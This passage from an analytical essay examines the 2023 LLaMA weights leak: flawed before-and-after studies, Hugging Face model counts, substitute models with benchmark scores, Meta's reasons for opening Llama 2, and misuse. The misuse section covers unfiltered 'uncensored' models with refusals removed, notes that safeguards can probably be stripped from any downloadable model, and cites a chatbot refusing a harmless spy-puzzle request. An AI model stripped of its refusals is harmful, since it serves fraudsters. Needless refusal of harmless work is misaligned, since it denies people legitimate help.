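Habibi left out the week from 24 February to 2 March, so the "after" period begins on 3 March, the day of the torrent. The omitted days were the only ones on which Meta's gated access was in place and the model had not yet leaked. The daily version also omits them. It covers 41 days per person, thirty before the announcement and eleven from 3 to 13 March. Habibi therefore measured, at best, the effect of the release rather than the effect of the leak.

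Adding the missing week to the data would not separate the effect of the leak from that of gated access. Activity fell during the week of gated access and rose after the leak, but researchers who got their weights from Meta in early March would have produced the same pattern. A week is also too short to show what thousands of people would have done with gated access, particularly when most of them were still waiting for it.

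Another event also complicates Habibi's before-and-after comparison. On 1 March, two days before the "after" period starts, OpenAI began selling programmers access to the model behind ChatGPT at a tenth of the price of its earlier equivalent. This gave language-model researchers something new and cheap to build with. Habibi considered GPT-4 and conference deadlines as rival explanations, and found no jump in the daily data after GPT-4 came out, but did not discuss the 1 March release.

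AI coding tools are another possible cause. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation* (2024), a study of GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, covers only the period before ChatGPT's release, because ChatGPT would also have affected its comparison group. Habibi's whole study period comes after that release. Language-model researchers may well have adopted such tools faster than people who worked on game engines, in which case their output would have grown faster even without LLaMA.

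The leak probably also mattered least to the people Habibi studied. They had contributed to published research, so many could likely have got the weights from Meta a few weeks later anyway.

Some of the researchers may be hobbyists, since anybody who fixed a bug in a paper's code counts as a contributor. The group sizes in Habibi's tables imply that about 3,500 researchers gave an academic affiliation on GitHub, 1,600 gave an industrial one, and about 1,300 gave neither. If the leak had been the main cause of the rise in activity, people without an affiliation should have gained the most. The published averages imply that their activity rose by about 118 per cent, slightly less than the academics'. This is only weak evidence that the leak was not the main cause, because the group is small and may include academics who didn't list their affiliation.

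### Counting models on Hugging Face

Counts of models on Hugging Face include hobbyists' work. The best-timed count is from *On the Origin of LLMs* (Gao and Gao, 2023), which collected the names of all 15,821 text-generation models on the site on 18 July 2023. Meta released Llama 2 that same day, so the count does not include its derivatives.

The word "llama" appeared 475 times in the model names, "vicuna" 238 times and "alpaca" 190 times. Together they account for at most 903 models, or about 6 per cent of the total. "Gpt2" appeared 1,597 times, but people had been adapting GPT-2 since 2019, while LLaMA had been out for less than five months. Vicuna's smaller version was already the fifth most downloaded text-generation model on the site.

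Names are a rough guide, as Gao and Gao acknowledged. Many LLaMA derivatives, such as WizardLM and Guanaco, mention none of the three words. The label "13b" appeared 770 times, which suggests that counting "llama" misses many derivatives, although other families also had models with 13 billion weights. But the count also includes OpenLLaMA, which its makers trained from scratch without Meta's weights. Compressed copies, which are not new models in the usual sense, also inflate the total. "GPTQ", the name of a compression method, appeared 393 times.

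Later counts have another problem, which is that they include Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) sorted 1,018 language models by type using their Hugging Face labels. It identified 69 as LLaMA and 223 as Llama 2, but another 217 were labelled only "llama". The number of first-generation models in the sample could therefore be anywhere from 69 to 286.

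Counts by named base model depend on when they are taken, because the lists keep changing. Huggyllama's re-upload of the smallest LLaMA eventually had 582 add-ons listed under it. An earlier copy of the Hugging Face page lists only 87, along with 16 complete fine-tuned models. At least 495 add-ons were therefore listed later, either because people made them later or because someone only then labeled their base model. A full count would also have to combine several re-uploads, including decapoda-research's, which is no longer online, and lesser-known ones such as *LLama 7B Hugging Face model*.

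*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and links derivatives to their parent models. Hugging Face has recorded accurate creation dates since March 2022, so anyone could use this dataset to chart LLaMA's descendants week by week through 2023. But the chart would have large gaps. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the labels and add-on settings of 2,556,240 models gave a usable link to a parent for only 750,495, or 29 per cent. Licence labels don't help to fill these gaps. Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives often carry more permissive licences than their parents, sometimes in conflict with the parents' terms.

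Even a complete family tree of LLaMA derivatives would not separate the effect of the leak from that of Meta's gated release, because almost every derivative, including those by approved laboratories, came out after the leak.

The trees are more useful for testing Sernau's idea that improvements accumulate. For every model that had both a parent and descendants, Wei and colleagues looked at the next 90 days and computed

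$$\frac{X - Z}{X + Y + Z},$$

where $X$ is the number of new models built on that model but not on its parent, $Z$ the number built on the parent but not on that model, and $Y$ the number built on both. A score of 1 means that everybody switched to the newer model, and −1 that everybody went back to the parent. The average was −0.53, and the most common score was close to −1. Most people, in other words, started again from a well-known base model and ignored other people's improved versions.

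This counts somewhat against Sernau, though less than it seems to. The data run to early 2026 and cover every kind of model. A popular parent model will also attract more activity than most of its descendants, even if a few are very influential. And people can build on each other's work without using each other's weights. Koala was trained using Alpaca's examples but started from LLaMA's weights, so a family tree would show the two as siblings.

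### Downloads, stars and citations

Hobbyists became much more important on Hugging Face in 2023, but apparently not because of LLaMA. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed the site's weekly download records back to June 2020. Models by individual users with no affiliation accounted for 16.5 per cent of downloads up to the end of 2022 and 34 per cent in 2023, while companies' share fell from 69 to 45 per cent. But text generation's share of downloads also fell over the same period, from 21 to 11 per cent. Longpre and colleagues attribute the change mainly to Stable Diffusion, an image generator for which users made thousands of add-ons in different artistic styles.

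The figures don't show that the leak had little effect, because the number of downloads can grow while the share falls, and Hugging Face could not count the many people who got LLaMA by torrent or from Presser's mirror. But they do mean that anyone who credits LLaMA with a rise in hobbyist activity in 2023 first needs to rule out another explanation.

GitHub stars, which users click to bookmark or applaud a project, are weak evidence of the leak's effect. Gerganov published llama.cpp a week after the leak, so there are no earlier stars to compare with, and people can star the program without having any model weights to run in it. A surge of stars in March 2023 would show only that many people wanted to run a language model at home. The number of people who reported problems or contributed code would be more informative, since most of them must have tried the program.

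Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that governments should require leading AI companies to publish small versions of their largest models. They call the uptake of LLaMA "a natural experiment" and use it as evidence that such releases would help research. Their figures include about 15,800 citations of the original paper, 58,000 stars for Meta's code, and more than 7.7 million downloads of a version on Hugging Face.

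In a natural experiment, an event affects some people but not others who are otherwise similar, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Upadhyay and colleagues have no such comparison group for LLaMA's users. Their figures also run to 2025 and explicitly combine LLaMA with later versions that Meta released openly. The citations would be weak evidence even without this mixing, since the paper was public from the first day and researchers could cite it without using the weights. The figures show that Meta's models became very popular, but they would look much the same whether the leak had sped up adoption by four months or by a day.

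### A study that could isolate the leak effect

*Beyond Code* (2025) is a good example of a natural experiment. It compared software developers in Italy, which suddenly lost access to ChatGPT in 2023, with developers in France and Portugal, 88,022 GitHub users in all. The LLaMA torrent reached every country at once, so a study of the leak would need to group developers another way. The obvious way is by whether Meta's rules allowed them to apply for access.

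Such a study could begin with everyone who had worked with earlier open language models, such as GPT-J or BLOOM, before 24 February 2023. Fixing the list at that date would avoid the selection problem in Habibi's study. The researchers would separate people with a university, laboratory or similar affiliation, whom Meta might have approved, from those without one. They would track all of each person's language-model work, not just work on LLaMA, because someone who drops a GPT-J project to start a LLaMA project may not be doing more work overall.

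Subtracting the eligible group's change after 3 March from the ineligible group's could give a badly wrong estimate of the leak's effect. The method assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the leak, but the gate was meant to treat them differently. Suppose that without the leak, eligible developers would have done four extra units of work that spring and ineligible developers none, and that with it, both groups did five. The subtraction gives zero, although the leak caused all five extra units in the ineligible group and one in the eligible group.

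Hobbyists who worked on image generators would be a useful third group, because they also had no affiliation but had little use for LLaMA. If language-model hobbyists became five units busier after 3 March and image hobbyists did not, the leak is a plausible cause. OpenAI's price cut on 1 March and the release of GPT-4 on 14 March are also plausible causes, since both would have excited language-model hobbyists more than image hobbyists. The researchers could check this by looking separately at projects that use only OpenAI's models. If those grew just as fast, general enthusiasm probably explains much of the rise.

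Much of the necessary data is public, including GitHub's activity records and the Hugging Face download history that Longpre and colleagues released. Deleted projects would be a problem, since Meta's copyright notice alone covered a network of 403 repositories. The most valuable records belong to Meta, which knows who applied for LLaMA, when, and what it decided. These would show how many hobbyists were given access, which otherwise has to be guessed from GitHub profiles. In Habibi's larger pool of 63,000 AI researchers, 22 per cent gave no usable affiliation, and the share among pseudonymous hobbyists must be far higher.

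Even with Meta's help, the study would have limits. Eligible developers used tools that outsiders wrote with leaked weights, so the leak would have affected both groups. Many people who ran LLaMA at home also never posted anything on GitHub. And the study could not show how long access would have stayed restricted if the weights had not leaked in March.

Meta's open release of Llama 2 on 18 July offers a second test. Activity should have risen more among outsiders than among researchers who already had approval if Meta's access rules and licence were still holding many outsiders back, but about equally in both groups if outsiders had been using the leaked weights freely since March. Llama 2 was also a better model with a commercial licence, so the comparison would have to exclude companies and focus mainly on hobbyists, who had little reason to care about commercial use.

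## How soon a freely available substitute would have arrived

The leak gave hobbyists whom Meta would have turned away a head start that lasted until another model of about the same quality became free to download.

A freely available substitute for LLaMA had arrived by 18 July 2023 at the latest, 137 days after the torrent, when Meta released Llama 2. It was better than LLaMA, and almost anyone could use it. Several other organisations published models before then, and if one of them was good enough to replace LLaMA, the head start from the leak was shorter. But without the leak, some of those models, and Llama 2 itself, might have come out later.

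### What people could download, and when

The scores in the table are averages over seven tests of reading, common sense and simple reasoning. Anand and colleagues ran the tests on the models that GPT4All supported, and a dash means they published no score. For comparison, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which wrote Alpaca's training examples, averaged 75.7. Several of the month-only dates come from the survey *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023).

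| Model | Largest free version, in billions of weights | Available | Days after the leak | Commercial use | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 | May 2021 | Earlier | Yes | 58.4 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 | February 2022 | Earlier | Yes | – |
| OPT, except the gated 175B version | 66 | From May 2022 | Earlier | No | – |
| BLOOM | 176 | July 2022 | Earlier | With restrictions | – |
| LLaMA (leaked) | 65 | 3 March 2023 | 0 | No | 61.0 (7B), 63.0 (13B) |
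| Dolly | 6 | 24 March 2023 | 21 | Doubtful | 60.1 |
| Cerebras-GPT | 13 | 28 March 2023 | 25 | Yes | – |
| Pythia | 12 | By April 2023 | At most 58 | Yes | 58.9 |
| Dolly 2.0 | 12 | 12 April 2023 | 40 | Yes | 58.4 |
| StableLM | 7 | April 2023 | 29–58 | Yes | 46.1 |
| MPT-7B | 7 | 5 May 2023 | 63 | Yes | 64.8 |
| OpenLLaMA | 7 | Unfinished version by 5 May 2023 | At most 63 | Yes | – |
| RedPajama-INCITE | 7 | May 2023 | 59–89 | Yes | – |
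| Falcon | 40 | June 2023 | 90–119 | Yes | 65.2 (7B) |
| Llama 2 | 70 | 18 July 2023 | 137 | Yes, except for the largest companies | – |

These averages probably understate the gap between GPT-J and LLaMA. On one of the seven tests, a set of easy science questions, GPT-J beat even the 13-billion-weight LLaMA, by 62.2 to 60.0. It lost to that model on every other test, so this result may reflect a problem with the testing. Without that test, GPT-J averages 57.8, the smallest LLaMA 62.4 and MPT-7B 64.0.

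The larger models from before the leak were not much help either. GPT-NeoX-20B had more than three times as many weights as GPT-J, but *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) reports that the model scored 53.8 per cent to GPT-J's 49.4 on a test of choosing the right ending for a passage. BLOOM's makers trained it on 46 human languages, which seems to have made it worse at English. *Pythia* (2023) reports that the 3-billion-weight BLOOM correctly predicted the last word of an English passage 52 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for a slightly smaller OPT.

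### Dolly and GPT4All as tests of the older models

Three weeks after the leak, the software company Databricks tried Alpaca's recipe on GPT-J, a two-year-old model. *Hello Dolly* (Conover, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes fine-tuning it on Stanford's examples for 30 minutes on one machine. Before the fine-tuning, GPT-J responded to a request for a love letter to Edgar Allan Poe with an imaginary discussion in which somebody advises against writing love letters to dead people. The fine-tuned model, Dolly, wrote a letter, though a strange one in which the writer remembers never wanting to see Poe again. When asked for five science fiction books, GPT-J rambled about procrastination, while Dolly gave a list that included a fantasy novel, *The Lord of the Rings*, and named *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* twice.

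Conover and colleagues emphasized how much better the model followed instructions, not the quality of its writing. They suggested that much of ChatGPT's appeal might come from training to follow instructions rather than from a larger or better base model. Willison, in his own post, *Hello Dolly*, agreed that the training had turned GPT-J into something that "felt a lot more like ChatGPT".

Hobbyists could do this too. Databricks published its code, but at first anyone who wanted the trained weights had to contact the company, according to It's FOSS. The uploader of *Dolly Replication* repeated the training in six hours on a workstation with two GPUs and posted the result. This required Alpaca's examples but not LLaMA's weights, and Stanford published the examples on 13 March, as it probably would have done without the leak. So even if LLaMA's weights had not leaked, people at home could have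 had a GPT-J that followed instructions by the second half of March.

The substitute would have been a weaker chatbot, though. Alpaca and Dolly used the same fine-tuning examples, but Alpaca was built on the smallest LLaMA and Dolly on the older GPT-J. Alpaca averaged 62.5 on the seven tests and Dolly 60.1, a gap of 2.4 points. Before fine-tuning, the gap between the two base models had been 2.6 points, so Stanford's examples had not made up for the older base model.

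GPT4All's developers switched from LLaMA to GPT-J, then returned to LLaMA. Their first version, a LoRA add-on for the smallest LLaMA, received more than 20,000 GitHub stars in a week. Many users wanted to use it commercially, which LLaMA's licence did not allow, so the team repeated the training on GPT-J, adding some examples such as poems and short stories. Four releases of the resulting model, GPT4All-J, had average scores between 57.8 and 58.6, against 60.3 for the LLaMA version. Disappointed that GPT4All-J did not beat other prominent open models, the team built its next model, GPT4All-Snoozy, on the 13-billion-weight LLaMA, which had better scores than GPT-J. Snoozy averaged 65.3, the best of any model GPT4All then offered.

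Some of that improvement came from a base model twice as large and from more training examples. Nomic AI's choice of base model is better evidence than the score. The company, which makes GPT4All, had a strong commercial reason to stay with GPT-J, but it went back to LLaMA, despite the research-only licence, because GPT-J was not good enough. Still, it had found GPT-J good enough to release several times, so without LLaMA it would probably have kept working on GPT-J.

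The gap looks larger on MMLU, the test covering 57 subjects. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gives about 25 per cent. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) lists scores of 25.8 for Dolly 2.0 and 26.8 for an OpenAssistant chatbot, both built on Pythia's largest version. Koala, built on a LLaMA of similar size, scored 45.0. The same collection includes ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Koala's rating was 965.7 and Dolly 2.0's was 822.7. Under the Elo formula, the expected share of votes for Koala in a direct comparison is

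$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(965.7 - 822.7)/400}} \approx 0.69.$$

Dolly 2.0 would therefore win about three comparisons in ten. Its makers also used different training examples, so the base model may not account for the whole difference. But someone who wanted a knowledgeable chatbot had good reason to prefer LLaMA to anything published by mid-April.

### From 137 days to 63

MosaicML's MPT-7B was the first new model with a good claim to match a LLaMA. MosaicML sold model-training services, and Databricks later bought it. According to Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B*, the model and the smallest LLaMA each came first on six of twelve tests, and both did better overall than other open models with up to 20 billion weights. In Anand and colleagues' averages, MPT-7B scored slightly higher than the smallest LLaMA.

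The results again differ on MMLU, where the smallest LLaMA scored 35.1. Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) reports 26.8 for MPT-7B and 26.2 for the smaller Falcon, barely better than guessing. Meta ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result, but *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* gives MPT-7B only 28.1. MPT-7B was probably a fair replacement for people who wanted to write stories, experiment with fine-tuning or run a chatbot at home, but it was a worse one for answering factual questions.

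It also couldn't replace the larger LLaMAs. MosaicML's later 30-billion-weight model, MPT-30B, scored 48.0 on MMLU, about the same as the 13-billion-weight LLaMA's 46.9. But at 4.5 bits per weight, MPT-30B takes up almost 17 gigabytes and the LLaMA only about 7.3, so a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory could run only the LLaMA. Falcon's 40-billion-weight version, in June, was closer in size to the two largest LLaMAs.

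How long a hobbyist without Meta's approval would have had to wait therefore depends on what the hobbyist wanted to do.

| What the hobbyist needed | First free substitute | Days after the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Any model that follows instructions | GPT-J with Alpaca's examples | 10–21 |
| Something like the smallest LLaMA | MPT-7B | 63 |
| Something like a larger LLaMA | Possibly Falcon's 40-billion-weight version | 90–119 |
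| Something at least as good as the largest LLaMA | Llama 2 | 137 |

The first row runs from Stanford's publication of the examples to Dolly. The second row seems the fairest comparison for the boom of March 2023, because most of the early home projects used the smallest LLaMA. Counting MPT-7B as comparable cuts the bound by more than half. Even so, most of the projects in Sernau's timeline appeared in those 63 days.

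Businesses that obeyed LLaMA's licence had to wait for MPT-7B or a similar model whether LLaMA leaked or not.

### Whether the leak hastened the substitutes

The figures above hold only if the other models would have come out on the same dates without the leak. If the leak brought MPT-7B's release forward by $h$ days, the hobbyist would have waited $63 + h$ days without the leak, or about three months if $h$ were 30.

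There are reasons to think $h$ was more than zero. MosaicML's researchers wrote that they had built their models in a few weeks, so they probably started after LLaMA leaked. They treated the smallest LLaMA as the standard to meet, and their first selling point was a licence for commercial use "(unlike LLaMA)". Every popular tool that ran only on LLaMA made a model without LLaMA's legal restrictions more valuable, and Nomic AI's users had asked for such a model.

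The substitutes depended more on Meta's publication of LLaMA than on the leak. Part of MPT-7B's training text came from RedPajama, a dataset that the company Together built in an attempt to reproduce LLaMA's training data. Together could work from Meta's paper, which had been public since 24 February. OpenLLaMA was also an attempt to reproduce LLaMA, and its developers trained it without Meta's weights. MosaicML did need LLaMA's weights to compare MPT-7B with LLaMA, but as an industrial laboratory it could have applied for access.

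The developers' stated motives support the same conclusion. Willison (2023) thought that MosaicML was releasing its models mainly to show how cheap and powerful its training service was. Conover and colleagues called Dolly "an open source clone of an Alpaca, inspired by a LLaMA", and wrote that many companies would rather own a model than hand sensitive data to a provider. They mentioned Meta's release of LLaMA to academic researchers but not the leak. Cerebras, which makes AI chips, published a family of models 25 days after the torrent, so it probably planned them before the leak. The Next Platform noted that the models ran on Cerebras's own machines as well as on ordinary GPUs.

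The leak could even have delayed some substitutes, because fewer people need a copy of a model they can already download. What happened with GPT-2 in 2019 shows how people respond when a developer holds a model back. OpenAI announced it in February of that year but waited until November to publish the largest version. Huang (2023), in *Open-source Language Models*, describes three projects in between:

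- In May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI described Grover, a model with GPT-2's design, and also held back its largest versions.
- In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, tried to reproduce GPT-2. His copy was much weaker than the original, and he did not release it.
- In August, two master's students at Brown University published a copy that performed about as well as the original. They had used about $50,000 of computing, which Google paid for.

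Outsiders with no experience of language models had therefore reproduced a restricted model within six months. MPT-7B came out 70 days after Meta announced LLaMA. By then, far more companies had the money and staff for such a project, and retraining the smallest LLaMA would have cost only about $165,000 in computing. If LLaMA had not leaked, the hobbyists who got the leaked copy would all have been looking for a free one instead. So it is unclear whether $h$ was positive, and a value of several months seems unlikely.

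### Why Meta opened Llama 2

The release of Llama 2 depended on one company's decision, Meta's. If the leak caused that decision, its indirect effect was much larger than the head start it gave people, because everything they later built on Llama 2 would be partly a result of the leak.

The best evidence that the leak mattered comes from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. In *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024), he recalled that demand for the leaked model had surprised him and other leaders. Researchers and developers wrote to him, to Zuckerberg and to Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, saying, in LeCun's paraphrase, that the model was "so valuable that you could create an entire industry". Goldman reports that these messages led to weekly calls in which Meta's leaders debated whether to open the next version. Some executives asked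 how Meta could charge for something it had given away, or what would happen if someone used the model for hacking. Zuckerberg heard all sides and then, according to LeCun, said, "Okay, we're just going to do it."

LeCun was speaking more than a year later, and he had wanted openness long before the leak. When Zuckerberg recruited him in 2013, LeCun's first question was whether Facebook would publish its AI work. Some of the discussion also came before the leak. By late January 2023, before anyone outside Meta had LLaMA, Zuckerberg had decided to hold weekly meetings on AI. GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up* also places the main argument before LLaMA's release, when LeCun proposed an open model and Meta's lawyers warned that it could attract regulators.

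Statements that Meta's leaders made between the leak and July are better evidence, because the leaders did not yet know how well Llama 2 would do. In May, LeCun argued in a New York Times interview, republished by the NZ Herald, that "the platform that will win will be the open one", and he called the growing secrecy at Google and OpenAI a "huge mistake". In June, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Meta had put off the question of commercial use for the first LLaMA. He thought the question for the next version was how to release it. The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI* reports that he also defended openness at an internal meeting, arguing that Meta's models were still limited and much smaller than Google's or OpenAI's.

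In the same interview, Zuckerberg said the boom had helped Meta save money. Programmers had rewritten LLaMA to run more efficiently, as in llama.cpp, so Meta could run its own versions with much less computing. He said Meta was also learning from outsiders' fine-tuning methods, and mentioned a project at Berkeley. The Berkeley researchers probably did not need the leak, but many of the people who tested and improved llama.cpp did. The leak gave Meta's leaders early evidence that outsiders would improve an open model for free.

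The leak may also have changed the options open to Meta's executives. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, told Goldman that the attempt to restrict LLaMA "felt a bit like Swiss cheese". After the restrictions had failed within a week, sending Llama 2 to thousands of approved researchers would have looked like a slower way of making it public. That left Meta to choose between keeping the next model to itself and releasing it openly. This is an inference from Clegg's remark, but it fits the choice that Goldman describes the executives debating.

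But the leak also gave opponents of openness a new argument. Two senators wrote to Zuckerberg about it on 6 June, the kind of attention Meta's lawyers had feared. A more cautious company might have responded by keeping Llama 2 closed.

### Other reasons for the decision

Competition is probably the strongest rival explanation. Google and OpenAI sold access to their models, while Meta made its money from advertising, so giving a model away cost Meta little and hurt its rivals. In *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* (Robison, 2023), Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said that a free model made it harder for Google or OpenAI to compete on price. The licence supports his reading. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission to use Llama 2, and nobody could use it to improve a competing language model. In *Meta’s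 LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative objected to Meta calling the model open source because of such restrictions.

Habibi found that, all else being equal, large technology companies were more likely than other businesses to open a language model. Habibi's explanation is that they own many products that a better model could improve, so they benefit from outsiders' work without selling the model. This explanation fits Meta well and doesn't depend on the leak.

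Another of Habibi's results does suggest that the leak played a small role in Meta's decision to open Llama 2. Developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open a model for every ten points by which it beat the best existing open model on a common test. Llama 2's largest version beat the largest LLaMA by about five points on MMLU. Without the leak, the best free alternative would have been weaker, so Meta would have given up a bigger lead by opening Llama 2. If that lead had been fifteen points, Habibi's figures would imply that Meta was about ten percentage points less likely to open the model. This is only a rough guide to Meta's decision because it comes from a pattern across many developers.

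Meta often shared its AI work, but in early 2023 it did not do so by default with large language models, so this habit explains the release of Llama 2 less well than the company suggested. A week and a half after the release, Al-Dahle (2023), in *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2*, called open source "part of our DNA". Meta had given away PyTorch, now the leading software for building AI models, and Joelle Pineau, its head of AI research, hoped that Llama would improve in the same way. But Meta had gated both OPT-175B and LLaMA. LeCun attributed the restrictions on LLaMA to the reaction to Galactica, a chatbot for scientific texts that Meta had withdrawn in November 2022 after three days of criticism. Fast Company Middle East reports that he had often seen the company hold back technology for fear of lawsuits and public anger.

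Meta's own application form also showed demand for the model. When it announced Llama 2, Meta cited more than 100,000 requests for access to LLaMA and "the amazing things" that researchers had built with it. It did not mention the leak, which must have prompted some of the requests. Even without the leak, Meta would have received many applications and seen Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala.

Llama 2 drew more than 150,000 download requests in its first week, or about 21,000 a day, compared with roughly 700 a day for LLaMA between February and July. Much of the difference comes from comparing a launch week with nearly five months, and from Llama 2's commercial licence. Still, demand for an official model was large even after the leaked one had circulated for four and a half months. Many of the people who requested Llama 2 probably had no use for leaked weights or did not want to take the legal risk.

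The leak probably made Meta somewhat more willing to open Llama 2 and may have brought the release forward. But Meta already had strong commercial reasons to open it, and advocates who had argued for doing so before LLaMA existed. If, without the leak, Meta had waited until the end of 2023, someone who needed a model as good as the largest LLaMA might have had to wait 303 days instead of 137, unless another company published one first. Someone who needed only the equivalent of the smallest LLaMA could still have downloaded MPT-7B, which did not depend on Meta's decision.

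## Unfiltered models and misuse outside the gate

The leak gave spammers, fraudsters and makers of sexual chatbots the same early access to LLaMA as harmless hobbyists. Meta's stated rules would have excluded most of them, so any extra harm they did with the leaked weights resulted from the leak. How much extra harm they did depends on what they could already do with other tools.

### The senators' letter to Meta

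Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg that Meta had apparently done no meaningful risk assessment, and they called the release's protections "seemingly minimal" (U.S. Senate, 2023). The charge that Meta had barely vetted its applicants appears only in the accompanying press release, Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse After ‘Leak’* (2023). In the letter, the senators asked Meta how it had vetted applicants, so they probably did not know.

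The main example of harmful output was a note in which the writer pretends to be somebody's son and asks for money. ChatGPT refused to write it, while LLaMA complied. LLaMA also gave answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. Any base model, including GPT-J, would behave this way because it hasn't been trained to refuse.

Three months after the leak, the senators had few cases of actual misuse to cite. People had used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations there, and Stanford had taken down its Alpaca demonstration after it gave false and troubling answers. The Tinder users probably needed the leak, but what they did was much less serious than fraud or malware. Stanford could have run its demonstration with weights from Meta. The senators also acknowledged that people had used ChatGPT, which nobody could download, for malware, phishing and financial fraud.

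The senators asked Meta to reply by 15 June and include anything it knew about LLaMA's use in fraud and spam on its own platforms. That would have been some of the best evidence available, but Meta does not appear to have published a reply. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment. In July, *Meta has its own ideas about AI regulation* (Oremus and Nix, 2023) quoted Nick Clegg as saying that Meta "obviously" had not intended the whole model to become public. Later that month, WFAE (2023) reported that Meta could not rule out the use of Llama 2 for fraud or disinformation, though Clegg said the model could also help prevent them.

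### Predictions of spam and phishing

The Verge reported that when the weights leaked, the cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". A month later, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) predicted in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* that a single scammer would be able to run hundreds or thousands of cons at once, in any language. They were writing about language models in general, so their forecast did not depend on the leak.

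Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubted that a wave of misuse was coming. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, published within days of the leak, they pointed out that GPT-J was only slightly less capable and had been available for years. They knew of no documented malicious use of such models outside a research study. They thought malicious use was unlikely to have gone unnoticed, because reporters had found plenty of misuse without malicious intent, such as students cheating on homework.

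Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that spammers could already write messages easily, and that their real difficulty was finding the few people who would fall for a scam. They cited Cormac Herley's claim that scammers make their e-mails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible reply. Kapoor and Narayanan later stopped using Herley's paper as support, after Jenna Burrell pointed out, drawing on years of fieldwork, that scammers' stories had become more plausible over time. If plausible stories work better, a tool that writes them should help scammers somewhat.

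Vipul Ved Prakash, who had helped build a widely used anti-spam system, told VentureBeat that spammers had much cheaper options than LLaMA. His company, Together, was building open models, so he had an interest in the outcome. He was also talking about bulk spam, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan thought the greater danger was a model that could hold a personalised conversation with its victim. Schneier and Raghavan had a similar fear.

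Kapoor and Narayanan proposed that people should rethink the risk if there were still no reports of malicious use after a few months. By June the senators could cite only the Tinder users and Alpaca, so the doubters had predicted better than Ladish. But the lack of reports is weak evidence, since nobody keeps a central record of what people generate on their own machines. Even if a victim suspects that AI wrote a phishing e-mail, the text will rarely show whether it came from LLaMA or ChatGPT.

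Criminals took up AI in the following years. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that its use in scams, fraud and blackmail was well documented, but that systematic data on how often this happens remained limited. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people had help from AI, involving at least eleven tools, according to *Guardrails Under Test* (2026). Neither source connects these harms to the leaked LLaMA, and by then criminals had many better models available.

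Some malicious users may not have wanted LLaMA even in 2023. The maker of WormGPT, a chatbot advertised to cybercriminals that summer, reportedly built it on GPT-J. If so, the maker didn't need the leak. This is only suggestive, because people who sell criminal software are not reliable sources on how they made it.

### Models with the refusals removed

Eric Hartford's unfiltered versions of WizardLM are a clearer case of something Meta's gate would have stopped. Hartford illustrated his complaint about existing chatbots with a word puzzle in which a secret agent has to hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a set of quotations. The chatbot replied that it could not assist with espionage. Refusals like this blocked harmless requests, but removing all refusals also helped people who wanted to do harm. On the Hugging Face page for *WizardLM 33B V1.0 Uncensored*, the uploader told users that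 the model had "no guardrails" and that they were responsible for what they did with it, as with a knife or a car.

Hartford used a re-upload of LLaMA. Meta might conceivably have approved him for access, since Plushcap's *Run Llama 2 uncensored locally* describes him as a machine learning engineer, and some engineers work at industrial research laboratories. But approval would not have let him release complete LLaMA-based models publicly. Others then made his models easier to run. In May, somebody repackaged one of the larger ones for llama.cpp in several compressed sizes, according to Hugging Face's *Eric Hartford's 'uncensored' WizardLM 30B GGML*.

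The model Meta gave to approved researchers had not been trained to refuse requests, so Hartford had no safety training by Meta to undo. He gave the public a model that followed instructions and seldom refused. Without the leak, somebody could have made a weaker one from GPT-J in March, or one about as good as his smallest model from MPT-7B in May.

The release of Llama 2 in July would have ended the delay anyway. Developers soon made unfiltered versions of that model too, and the article in *Guardrails Under Test* concludes that people can probably remove the safeguards from any model with downloadable weights.

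### Role-play and sexual chatbots

People who wanted chatbots for role-play were among the first to get the leaked weights. The leaker posted the torrent in 4chan's "AI Chatbot General" thread, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023). Many role-play users were unhappy with commercial services. Character.AI, a website for talking to imitations of famous or fictional people, had restricted sexual conversations, and OpenAI could ban customers who broke its rules.

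Weiss and Sternlicht (2024) interviewed 18 developers and founders for *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions*. Jerry Meng, who made the chatbot Kindroid, told them the LLaMA leak had been "pivotal in getting it in the hands of tinkerers". A developer who uses the name Belladore had made Allie, a sexual chatbot that sometimes acted out violent fantasies. Belladore said the jump in quality from earlier open models to LLaMA "was huge".

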